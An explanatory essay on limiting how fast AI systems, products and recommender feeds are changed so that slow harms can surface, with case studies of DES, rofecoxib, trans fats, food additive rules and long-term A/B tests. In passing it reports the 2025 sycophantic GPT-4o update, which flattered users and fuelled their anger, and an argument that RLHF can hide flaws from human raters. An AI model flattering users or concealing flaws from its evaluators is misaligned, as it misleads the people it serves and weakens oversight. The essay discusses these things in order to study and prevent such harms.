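# Pacing optimization to the slowest feedback signal when some harms appear only late

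## Fast signals and late harms

Pacing optimization to the slowest feedback signal means limiting how quickly a system changes, so that evidence of slow harm can arrive in time to affect the next change. Suppose a company runs an advice app. Every week it adjusts the app toward answers that users rate highly, and every six weeks it releases the accumulated changes as a new version. If the first version harms regular users in a way that takes eighteen months (78 weeks) to show, the company will have released thirteen versions, including the first, before anyone sees the harm.

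By then a regular user has used all thirteen versions. Some of the harm may come from version 1, some from version 4, and some from a pair of changes that would be harmless apart. The company can't separate these causes using its records, because every user got every version in the same order. More harm could also appear after the company stops in week 78. Version 13 went out in week 72, and if its effects are equally slow, they will show around week 150.

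A six-week cycle is realistic for AI products. Anthropic released version 4.6 of its Opus model in February 2026, 4.7 in April and 4.8 in May, according to the newsletter post *AI Releases Are Accelerating...Even More?*. Another newsletter, *The Release Clock*, counted 23 flagship releases from seven AI developers in the first half of 2026, or roughly one every eight weeks for each developer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. A single update often combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately.

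### Signals, proxies and speed

A *fast signal* is feedback that arrives soon enough to steer the next update, such as a rating, a click or a purchase. A *late signal* is feedback about a harm or benefit that people can observe only long after the action that caused it. Whether a signal is fast or late depends on the update schedule, so a monthly survey is fast for a company that releases once a year but late for one that releases every week. A *proxy* is a quantity that a company measures and optimizes in place of what it wants. *Optimization speed* is how much a system's behaviour, or the number of people it reaches, changes per unit of time, so a company that gives an unchanged model to ten times as many people has still moved fast.

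Two common techniques use fast signals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and engineers adjust the model to produce highly rated answers more often. Usually a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, so training doesn't have to wait for a person to judge each answer. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a random group of users and compares them with the users who still have the old one. OpenAI runs such tests with a small number of users before a launch and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. An A/B test could in principle run for two years, but its result would then be a late signal.

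Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", applies to both techniques. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of a university department that counts publications because it cannot easily measure good research. At first, raising the count improves the research. But the staff have limited time, and eventually they raise the count by neglecting originality and flooding journals with variations of the same paper.

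Neth also gives a numerical example. The value of a situation is x + y, say happiness plus beauty, where neither can fall below zero and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The total is highest, at 6.64, when both are about 3.32. Suppose both start at 3 and an optimizer maximizes x alone. If it uses up the spare resources first, the total rises from 6 to about 6.6. After that, raising x requires lowering y, and the total falls to about 4.25 by the time y reaches zero. If both start at 2, however, the same end point is a slight improvement, from 4 to 4.25. Whether maximizing a proxy does harm, and how much, therefore depends on the starting point and on how low the neglected quantity can go.

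Pacing matters when the true value peaks and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. *Overshoot* is how far a system moves past that peak before late evidence stops it.

The software writer Hillel Wayne argues in *In Defense of Slow Feedback Loops* that fast feedback speeds up Goodhart's law. People who can check a measure more often can try more changes, and they will find more that raise the measure while hurting the goal. Many of these changes are also tiny, and a team that measures once a week will notice only large effects. Wayne calls this mostly speculation and notes, as a counterexample, that a team that sees its bug tracker once a week can still game it by writing new features as slowly as possible. Wayne suggests keeping one or two slow checks alongside the many fast ones. Pacing goes further by limiting how far the fast loop may run ahead of the slow one, though a company can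 still collect ratings every day.

### The four parts of the detection lag

The *detection lag* is the time from first exposure to a response. It has four parts (onset, accumulation, attribution and response), and the eighteen months in the example cover only the first two.

Onset is the time a harm takes to develop in the people who use the system. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study in which cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first and then gradually lost expertise. Nobody could have measured that loss in the second week, however many specialists took part. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), an economic model of when to hold a technology back, distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from scaling up, from learning by waiting. A large launch watched for years may reveal more than a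 large launch watched briefly and a small trial watched for years combined, because some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed.

Accumulation is the time until there are enough cases to stand out from the background. One person seeing friends less often looks like ordinary life. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that the companies behind AI systems may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects, which leaves only reports from the people affected. Automated monitoring has gaps even for technical failures. In an analysis they cite of generative AI cloud services, humans reported 38.3% of the incidents. AI also lacks a widely adopted system for recording near misses, which mature high-risk industries have. With more users, cases would accumulate sooner, but more people would be harmed.

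Attribution means tracing the cases to a cause. As Denton and colleagues point out, users meet AI alongside many other personal, social and environmental influences. This makes it hard to tie an outcome to a particular model behaviour, even when there is only one version of the model. Investigators need records of how people used the system, what it did, and which design decisions changed after release. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data raises privacy concerns, and that deployers may not be able to monitor some of the context that users provide. When the harm is slow, somebody must also have decided eighteen months earlier to keep the right records.

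Response is the time needed to decide what to do and do it. Legal deadlines mainly affect this last part. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Those deadlines can start running only once somebody knows there is an incident to report. In the example, if tracing the cause takes six months and the fix another six weeks, the company will have released nineteen versions before the harm from the first one leads to any change.

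When a harm shows in the conversation itself, a company can detect and reverse it within days. On Friday, 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that was markedly sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and fuelling their anger. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. A week after the rollout, its early assessment was still only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. Identifying the cause would be much harder for a company looking back over thirteen versions instead of a single update.

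### Three problems with a measure

People complain of a "bad metric" in at least three different situations, and slowing down does not help equally in all of them.

Sometimes a proxy omits something. A department's publication count would not measure originality even if the department waited ten years to read it.

Sometimes the proxy measures the right thing too early. A user's opinion of advice is worth asking for, but RLHF usually collects it before the user has acted on the advice or checked it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks for a rating straight after a chatbot conversation and again when it detects a related event later, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, the extension captured 182 conversations from eight participants, 71 of them with a follow-up. Ratings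 of trust and relevance changed the most, and most revisions of trust were downward (p = 0.045 for the change in trust). Participants attributed the revisions more to checking outside sources and revisiting their options than to the passing of time. The study shows that the same person can answer the same question differently later, but eight people are far too few to estimate how often this happens, and the detected event doesn't prove that anyone followed the advice. OpenAI similarly said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in its sycophantic update, according to a company statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

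Sometimes a measure is good but arrives late, such as a test of the cancer specialists' unaided skill after a year, or the medical records that reveal a drug's slow side effects.

Late feedback tends to cause the other two problems. Training needs a plentiful signal, and *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for their users' wellbeing, describes a credit-assignment problem, meaning that it is hard to tell which earlier action deserves credit or blame for a later result. As the time horizon grows, feedback becomes sparse and noisy, and optimization drifts toward whatever signal is dense and available. Developers who can't get the late measure therefore substitute engagement or rated helpfulness, which may leave out what they cared about or measure it too early. Denton and colleagues add that evidence on long-term effects generally emerges after a model has been developed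 and rarely informs the objectives or data for the next one. Where that is so, waiting for the evidence helps only if someone uses it to decide what to change.

When a harm shows up in a late measurement, pacing addresses the problem directly, because the company holds back the next large change until that measurement is in. When no measurement covers the harm, pacing helps only if somebody eventually notices it another way. A department that chases publications more slowly will still ruin its research, and the delay is useful only if a colleague objects in the meantime. The forum essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives a reason to fear that nobody will. It argues that trial and error depends on people seeing what went wrong, and that RLHF interferes with this by fixing the problems human raters can see and making the remaining ones harder to spot. The essay offers no experimental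 evidence for this, but it identifies a real limit of pacing, which cannot catch a harm that never becomes visible.

### Where the idea comes from

The principle has no canonical source or settled name. One root is *Leverage Points*, in which the systems analyst Donella Meadows ranked the places where people can intervene in a system. One of these places is the length of delays relative to the rate at which the system changes. An eighteen-month delay is harmless in a product that changes once a decade. Meadows observed that delays are often hard to change, and that slowing the system down offers more leverage.

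*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, a forum post about whether AI capabilities could suddenly outrun human control, uses the term "optimization slack" for the gap in time, information and causation between learning and feedback. Its extreme case is evolution, where a brain learns for a lifetime but natural selection acts on one noisy result, whether the animal reproduced. The post suggests that a model with RLHF on every output has very little slack. That seems right about time but wrong about information, since a rating can come within seconds and still contain nothing about what the answer led to. Another forum post, under the heading *Basic argument*, proposes an "adaptive limit", a maximum rate at which an economy can absorb new technology, because prices and other adjustments take time. It argues that growth beyond the limit adds risks and costs and generally no benefit. Koh and Sanguanmoo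 come closest to a formal statement with their speed limit, a cap on how much a technology may scale up per unit of time, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in.

Setting a pace starts with finding the late harms, because the slowest one that matters determines how long to wait. The next step is to shorten that wait, since an earlier warning allows a faster pace at the same risk. A developer or regulator can then calculate a speed from the remaining lag. That speed may still be the wrong choice, because waiting also delays benefits, and some evidence comes only from use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a version of this problem for governments as the "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. Once a developer or regulator has decided that waiting is worthwhile,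 they can apply the limit in training by capping how far each round can move the model, and in deployment by capping how quickly new versions reach people.

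## Drugs and food: how long harm took to appear

A company or regulator can estimate how long a harm could stay hidden by looking at how long similar harms stayed hidden in the past. For each past case, it needs four dates: when people began using the product in large numbers, when the harm first appeared in them, when someone traced it to the product, and when someone acted.

Drugs and food are useful cases because both have long records and similar late harms. People judge taste, price and pain relief within minutes or hours, while heart disease, cancer and effects on children take years to appear. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but it may add many ingredients to food if it judges them safe itself.

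### How drug testing ties exposure to evidence

A new drug reaches people in stages. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), phase 1 involves 20 to 100 volunteers for several months and mainly tests dose and safety. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients, lasts one to four years, and usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. A bad result at any stage can stop the next one, so more people receive the drug only after a smaller group has tried it.

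A trial phase can last for years even though each patient takes the drug only briefly. According to MDedge, most of the pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. For drugs intended for long-term use in conditions that are not life-threatening, a 1994 international guideline recommends testing about 1,500 people in total, but only 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a particular reaction, statisticians can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100 people a year will have it. A reaction that affects one person in a thousand, or begins in the third year, could easily be missed.

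After approval, the number of people taking a drug no longer depends as closely on the evidence about it. It can grow from thousands to millions as fast as doctors will prescribe the drug. The FDA collects reports of suspected reactions from doctors, patients and manufacturers, searches medical and insurance records, and can order further studies. Of 110 drugs it approved between 2009 and 2012, 97 came with at least one such order, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes a shift over the past decade toward gathering evidence after approval, while faster approval routes often accept fewer and shorter trials, some based on early measures that may mislead. An order to run a study doesn't normally limit how many people take the drug in the meantime.

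### Estimating the lag from 222 drugs

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed every new drug that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 222 in all, until February 2017. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 drugs (32.0%) had at least one of these events. There were 61 boxed warnings and 59 communications but only 3 withdrawals, so the usual result was that doctors learned to use the drug more carefully. The median first event came 4.2 years after approval, and the middle half came between 2.5 and 6.0 years.

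If the FDA had restricted sales of every drug for 4.2 years, half of the 71 drugs, or about 16% of all 222, would still have gone on general sale before their first safety event. With a six-year restriction, the share would have been about 8% of all 222. Both shares would probably have been higher in practice, because cases would have accumulated more slowly under restricted sales.

The lag also depends on what counts as an event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 and reports a median lag of only 2.2 years, with 69.2% of the drugs affected, but it counts any new warning or precaution on the label as an event. An older study of boxed warnings, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, found that only half came within seven years of a drug's introduction. The same study estimated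 that a drug had a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years.

Some drugs warranted a longer wait than others. Downing and colleagues found 3.8 times the rate of safety events among psychiatric drugs, 2.2 times among drugs with accelerated approval, and 1.9 times among drugs that the FDA approved close to its legal deadline. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest. Approval just before the deadline may therefore have been a warning sign, but a quick review was not one in itself.

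The median of 4.2 years runs from approval to official action, so it includes both the time the harm took to appear and the time people took to notice it and act. Separating the two requires looking at individual cases.

### Diethylstilbestrol: harm in the next generation

Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen first made by British chemists in 1938, was approved by the FDA in 1947 for preventing miscarriage. Doctors and patients could see within months whether a pregnancy continued. Most pregnancies did, as most would have without the drug. In 1953 William Dieckmann and colleagues in Chicago published a placebo-controlled trial in about 1,650 pregnant women that found no benefit, but doctors went on prescribing DES for another eighteen years.

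Between 1966 and 1969, a Boston hospital treated seven young women for a vaginal cancer that doctors had hardly ever seen at that age. Arthur Herbst and colleagues added an eighth patient and compared each of the eight with four other women born at about the same time. *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, published in April 1971, reported that seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, and none of the 32 other mothers had. That November, the FDA told doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women.

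The lag for DES was 24 years, mostly because the cancer didn't appear until the patients were between 15 and 22. It took about five more years for cases to accumulate and be linked to the drug, and the response took seven months. Eight cases were enough only because the cancer was so rare; nobody would have noticed the extra cases of a common cancer. Even among women whose mothers took DES, it affects roughly one in a thousand.

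DES also caused common problems that took far longer to measure. Robert Hoover and colleagues reported in 2011 that 33.3% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility, compared with 15.5% of unexposed women. By 1971, some 5 to 10 million American mothers and children had been exposed to the drug, and the youngest daughters would not reach the age of greatest cancer risk until around 1990.

A regulator could not have waited 24 years for every drug, but the 1953 trial had already removed the reason for prescribing this one. Acting on that result would have prevented most of the exposure over the last 18 years.

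### Rofecoxib: five years on sale

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller designed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and Merck withdrew it worldwide on 30 September 2004. In those five years and four months, US doctors wrote 106.7 million prescriptions for it, according to HealthDay. More than 80 million people took it worldwide.

The decisive evidence came from a trial of a different use for rofecoxib, which Merck hoped would prevent bowel polyps. In the trial, reported in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005), researchers gave 1,287 patients the drug and 1,299 a placebo for up to three years. The trial plan included a check on heart risks. Forty-six patients on rofecoxib had a confirmed heart attack, stroke or other clotting event,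 compared with 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patients a year (relative risk 1.92, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The outside safety board recommended stopping the trial two months early.

At those rates, researchers running an ordinary approval trial, with 500 patients on the drug and 500 on placebo for six months, would expect about four events on the drug and two on placebo. They could not distinguish that difference from chance. The polyp trial detected the harm because it was larger and longer and had a placebo group.

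The data did not support the claim by Bresalier and colleagues that rofecoxib's extra cardiovascular risk became apparent only after 18 months. Such a delay would matter for setting a pace, because no shorter trial could have found the harm. The journal corrected the paper because the text had misdescribed a statistical test, and its statistical consultant concluded that the data could not show a shorter course to be safe (NEJM Clinician, 2006). The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), found the data compatible with an early rise in risk. Blood pressure had differed between the two groups from about the fourth week.

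If the harm began early, much of the lag was the time needed to accumulate evidence and attribute the harm to the drug. A trial in 2000 had compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, and found 2.38 times the risk of a cardiovascular event with rofecoxib, as Karha and Topol report. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, tested this explanation by pooling the trials in the order they had appeared. By the end of 2000 the relative risk of a heart attack was already 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33), and the protective effect of naproxen in other studies was too small to account for it. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. On that view, the evidence took about nineteen months to build up, and Merck then took nearly four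 years to withdraw the drug.

That may be too hard on the people deciding at the time. *Tips from Other Journals*, published by AAFP, shows that in the same pooled data the relative risk was 2.93 against naproxen but 1.04 against placebo. The placebo comparison was so small that the true value could have been anywhere from 0.34 to 3.12, and the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance. The naproxen explanation was therefore still possible, though poorly supported. Ross and colleagues later pooled 30 trials and dated the first significant sign of risk to mid-2001. MDedge reported that Merck called their methods flawed and that all of them had worked as consultants for people suing the company. The FDA had a warning added to the label in 2002, but *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* points out that large enough randomized trials were still lacking. Nobody had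 been required to run such a trial before sales reached the tens of millions.

### Trans fats: a century in food

Partial hydrogenation turns liquid vegetable oil into a cheap solid fat that keeps well, and it also creates trans fats. Procter & Gamble began selling Crisco, a shortening made this way, in 1911. Manufacturers later used partially hydrogenated oil in margarine and packaged baked goods. From the 1960s, many people chose margarine because they believed it was better for the heart than butter.

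*Effect of Dietary trans Fatty Acids* (Ronald Mensink and Martijn Katan, 1990) reported a trial in which 59 healthy adults ate three diets for three weeks each. The diets were identical except for about a tenth of the calories, which came from trans fat, saturated fat or oleic acid (the main fat in olive oil). Compared with oleic acid, trans fat raised LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, by 0.37 mmol/L and lowered HDL cholesterol, which is associated with less heart disease, by 0.17 mmol/L. Saturated fat raised LDL slightly more but left HDL unchanged. The trial left room for doubt because the dose of trans fat was several times what most people ate, and three weeks on each diet was too short to show an effect on heart attacks. In 1993 Walter Willett and colleagues reported that, among some 85,000 American nurses followed for eight years, those who ate the most trans fat had about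 50% more coronary heart disease than those who ate the least.

The response took another two decades. Denmark limited trans fats in 2003. The United States required labels to list them from 2006, and in 2015 the FDA decided that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer generally recognized as safe. It gave companies until June 2018 to stop using them, and longer for some products. The FDA estimated that average intake had already dropped from about 4.6 grams a day in 2003 to about 1 gram in 2012, so labels and public pressure probably reduced intake more than the ban did.

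The ban decision came 104 years after 1911, but heart disease doesn't take a century to develop. Laboratories could separate LDL from HDL by the 1950s, so someone could have run a three-week feeding trial decades before 1990, but no law required one.

### The "generally recognized as safe" route

Companies had sold partially hydrogenated oils under an exemption that dates from 1958, when Congress required FDA approval for new food additives but exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS). These substances must meet the same safety standard as additives, a reasonable certainty of no harm, and the supporting data must be public. But a company can decide for itself that a substance qualifies and start selling it without telling the FDA.

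Many companies voluntarily notify the FDA, which received 1,309 notices between 1998 and March 2025. According to the agency's economic analysis, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, 961 ended with no further questions, 23 with a finding of insufficient evidence, and 231 when the company asked the agency to stop evaluating. The rest were pending. The analysis assumes that another 1,000 to 3,000 substances are in use without any notice. Investigators can't establish when exposure to those substances began, and the analysis acknowledges that the agency may learn one is unsafe only after a public health concern emerges.

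In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore ending companies' right to decide in private that a substance is generally recognized as safe (NutraIngredients, *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications*, 2026). The FDA's narrower proposed rule of 11 August 2026, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), would require companies to notify the agency of these decisions, and the public can comment until 9 December. According to the law firm AGG's *Self-GRAS No More?*, companies could keep selling a substance before they send the notice and while the FDA reviews it. AGG also expects a court challenge, because the FDA said in 2016 that it had no express authority to require notices. Officials repeated in October that the exemption from approval would stay (Sherman, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*,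 2026). The consumer organization Consumer Reports called the proposal disappointing. If the rule becomes final, companies will have about twenty months to comply, going by the dates in Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?*.

Compulsory notices would make it easier to trace harm to an ingredient, since the FDA would have a record of what went into food and why the company thought it safe. They would not make harm appear any sooner, and they would not limit sales according to the evidence so far, as the phases of drug trials limit exposure.

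### Ultra-processed food: a lag still running

Ultra-processed foods, such as soft drinks, packaged snacks and many ready meals, are industrial products made largely from extracted or modified ingredients and additives. The Brazilian researcher Carlos Monteiro and colleagues proposed the category in 2009, when people had already been eating such foods for decades. These foods now supply about 55% of calories in the United States.

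Kevin Hall and colleagues ran the first randomized trial of ultra-processed diets, reported in *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (2019). Twenty adults lived in a US government research hospital for four weeks and spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The meals offered were matched for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people ate as much as they liked. They ate about 500 calories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, whereas they lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. They rated the two diets about equally pleasant, so a company that tested only for taste would have missed the problem.

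Newer trials found smaller effects in the same direction. Samuel Dicken and colleagues (2025) put 55 adults in England on each diet for eight weeks, and both diets followed official healthy-eating advice. Participants lost 2.06% of their body weight on minimally processed food and 1.05% on ultra-processed food. Jessica Preston and colleagues (2025) fed 43 young men each diet for three weeks, and the men gained about 1 kg more fat on the ultra-processed one even when the calories were equal.

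None of these trials lasted long enough to measure disease, so researchers rely on studies that follow people's ordinary diets. A review in *The Lancet* in November 2025 found that 92 of 104 such studies linked ultra-processed food to a higher risk of at least one chronic disease. But people who eat a lot of it also tend to be poorer and to smoke more, and statistical corrections for this are never complete. The category may also be too broad. Kenny Mendoza and colleagues (2024) found more heart disease among people who consumed sugary drinks and processed meat, but less among those who ate ultra-processed breakfast cereals and yogurt. NutraIngredients reported that the US government sent its first proposed definition of ultra-processed food for final review only in August 2026. The evidence that these diets lead people to overeat is fairly good, but the evidence on which products cause disease,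 and how, is still weak.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Fast signal | Late signal | Lag | People exposed by the time of action | What had hidden the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Pregnancy continues | Cancer and infertility in daughters | 24 years (1947–1971) | 5–10 million in the US, mothers and children | Harm fell on the next generation, about 20 years later |
| Rofecoxib | Pain relief, fewer ulcers | Heart attacks and strokes | 5 years 4 months (1999–2004) | Over 80 million worldwide | Short trials, a common disease, and a rival explanation |
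| Trans fats | Taste, price, shelf life | Coronary heart disease | 104 years to the ban decision (1911–2015) | Nearly everyone in the US, about 320 million | A common disease with many causes, and no required trial |
| Ultra-processed food | Taste, price, convenience | Obesity; possibly heart disease and diabetes | Still running | Most of the US population, with no general action yet | No agreed category until 2009, and no unexposed group |

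The table does not isolate the effect of drug regulation. DES went on sale under a law that required proof of safety, and Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. Food is also harder to study than drugs. Researchers can hide a drug in a capsule, but people know what they are eating, and they rarely keep to an assigned diet for years. Some of the lag for trans fats would therefore probably have remained even under drug-style rules. Those rules can also cause deaths by delaying good drugs.

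The cases are also famous because they went wrong, so anyone who estimated the chance of late harm from DES and rofecoxib would put it much too high. Of the 222 drugs in the study by Downing and colleagues, 151 had no safety event of the kinds they counted. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviews 24 follow-up studies that Korean law required. Where those studies measured effectiveness, the results were never very different from those of the original trials, and several of the studies reported no significant new safety information.

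The bias can run the other way for the length of the lag, because researchers can only time harms that somebody has found. If a drug approved in 2005 causes a disease after thirty years, the drug still counts among the 151, and the median of 4.2 years leaves it out. Past cases are therefore a better guide to how long accumulation, attribution and response take than to the slowest possible onset. To estimate onset, a developer has to consider how the harm would come about, including whether it would take weeks of raised blood pressure or the years in which a child grows up.

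## Recommender systems: what short experiments miss

A recommender system is software that chooses what each user sees next, such as the posts in a social media feed, the songs on a music app or the ads beside search results. A company that runs one can study slow effects far more easily than a drug or food company can, because it records what people do every day and can keep a random group on an older version for years. Most of its tests still end within weeks.

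### How engineers tune a feed

When a user opens the app, the system gathers the posts it could show and predicts how likely this user is to click on, comment on or share each one. It then combines the predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. According to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, the core of the score is typically a weighted sum:

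score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The full formula often has hundreds more terms and adjustments. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment, while post B has 6% and 3%. B scores higher (0.21 to 0.15) if a comment counts five times as much as a click, but A scores higher (0.11 to 0.09) if they count equally.

Engineers tune the feed by changing the weights, adding terms or improving the predictions. They A/B test the new version, usually for one or two weeks, and compare clicks and posts viewed. Then they ship the winner and start the next test from there. The prediction models also keep learning from new clicks, so the feed can change even when engineers do nothing. Advertising systems go through the same cycle, but engineers can also adjust the ad load, which is how many ads people see.

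*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Even at 10,000 experiments a year, a platform would run 15,000 before it saw a harm that takes eighteen months to appear.

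Ranking posts by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform longer, as companies intend. When researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, they spent on average 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. But people also engage with things they regret. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

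### Google: measuring what users learn

Showing more ads can raise clicks immediately, because there are more ads to click on. Over time, it can also cause ad blindness, in which people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. Suppose a change raises ad clicks by 5% at once, but over several months makes users 8% less likely to click on any given ad. A two-week test would show a gain, but clicks would end up about 3% lower than before the change (1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966).

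Running the test longer doesn't by itself separate the slow effect from the immediate one. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that the slow effect is often much smaller, and that the immediate effect varies with the season and with other updates. They found it basically impossible to correct for that variation with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

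In the first design, one group sees the changed ads for several months while another sees the usual ads. Then both groups see the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they learned earlier. The drawback is that researchers can measure this difference only after the treatment has ended.

Google's second design measures users' learning while the experiment is still running. Each day, Google shows the changed ads to a fresh random sample of ordinary users for that day only, and compares them with people who have been seeing the changed ads for months. Both groups see the same kind of ads on the same day, so the difference between them reflects what the second group has learned. (Google tracked browser cookies, which only roughly correspond to people.) In ten tests of different ad loads and ranking methods, users' willingness to click moved toward a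 new level along a roughly exponential curve.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the learning was driven by the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on, including both the ad's relevance and the page it led to. The slow effect was strong on smartphones, so Google cut the ad load in mobile search by about 50% over two years. They report that both users and the business benefited.

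### Pandora: a year before the effect settled

Google's studies usually lasted about three months, which would have been too short at Pandora, an internet radio service. Between June 2014 and April 2016, Pandora randomly assigned listeners on its mobile app to nine ad schedules, which combined three, four or six breaks an hour with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results for almost 35 million people. Those on the heaviest schedule heard 84% more ads per hour than those on the lightest.

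A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at the start and by 0.070% by the end of the 21 months. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, so a test of a month or two could have understated it by a factor of three. Only about 18% of the final loss came from people listening less on the days they used Pandora, and the rest came from people using it on fewer days or not at all. Such habits may change slowly, and people may need time to notice a few extra ads.

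The early estimate had the right sign. One more ad per hour was an increase of about 28% for the control group and eventually cut listening by 2.1%, so the total number of ads played would still have risen by about 25%. Whether that would have been profitable depends on the price of ads and on paid subscriptions, which also rose with ad load. The threefold error matters most to a company already close to the point where another ad stops being profitable.

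*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users. The effect on listening again took over a year to settle, while the effect on subscriptions settled in under six months. If Pandora had waited only for the subscription effect to settle before making changes, it would have acted before the full loss of listeners appeared.

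Benefits can build up slowly too. When Spotify ranked podcasts by how much long-term listening they would lead to, the test group spent 1.7% more minutes listening to podcasts in week eight. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) warns that early measurements may severely underestimate the final effect of such a change.

### When the early result has the wrong sign

In a few tests, the early result would have led the company to the wrong decision. Facebook ranks notifications partly by how likely a user is to open the app after receiving one, according to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*. This signal arrives quickly and favours sending more notifications. In an experiment described by Meta's analytics team in 2022, Facebook sent some users only the most relevant notifications. These users at first spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but after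 a year they spent more. They may have come to trust the notifications they still received. In separate work on Instagram, Meta (2022) focused on notifications that caused extra activity and sent substantially fewer overall, with no decline in engagement.

Sigerson and colleagues collected several comparisons of this kind:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent than control after a year |
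| Facebook drops some quality terms, such as a penalty for clickbait | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
| Pinterest adds notification badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |

The first three results changed sign, while the Pinterest result only shrank. Most people at the workshop thought that sign changes were rare, and that published accounts overstate how common they are because sign changes make better stories. Netflix researchers reviewed 200 experiments and found that the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of them. Microsoft researchers found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

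This is good evidence that a company doesn't need to test every small change for a year, but weaker evidence about slow effects, because two months would have been too short for Pandora's effect to settle. Companies also tend to stop tests early when the results look very bad, so they seldom measure the long-term effects of those changes. A platform running 10,000 tests a year would make 500 wrong decisions at an error rate of 5%, though many would concern changes too small to matter.

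Most changes of sign involved content quality or relevance, aggressive charging in games, or pricing. A company could therefore keep its two-week tests for most changes and run longer ones in these areas. It should also expect slow effects on how often people return. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that size exponentially, a two-week test captures a little over a quarter of it, and a three-month test about seven-eighths.

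### Harm to wellbeing may not reduce usage

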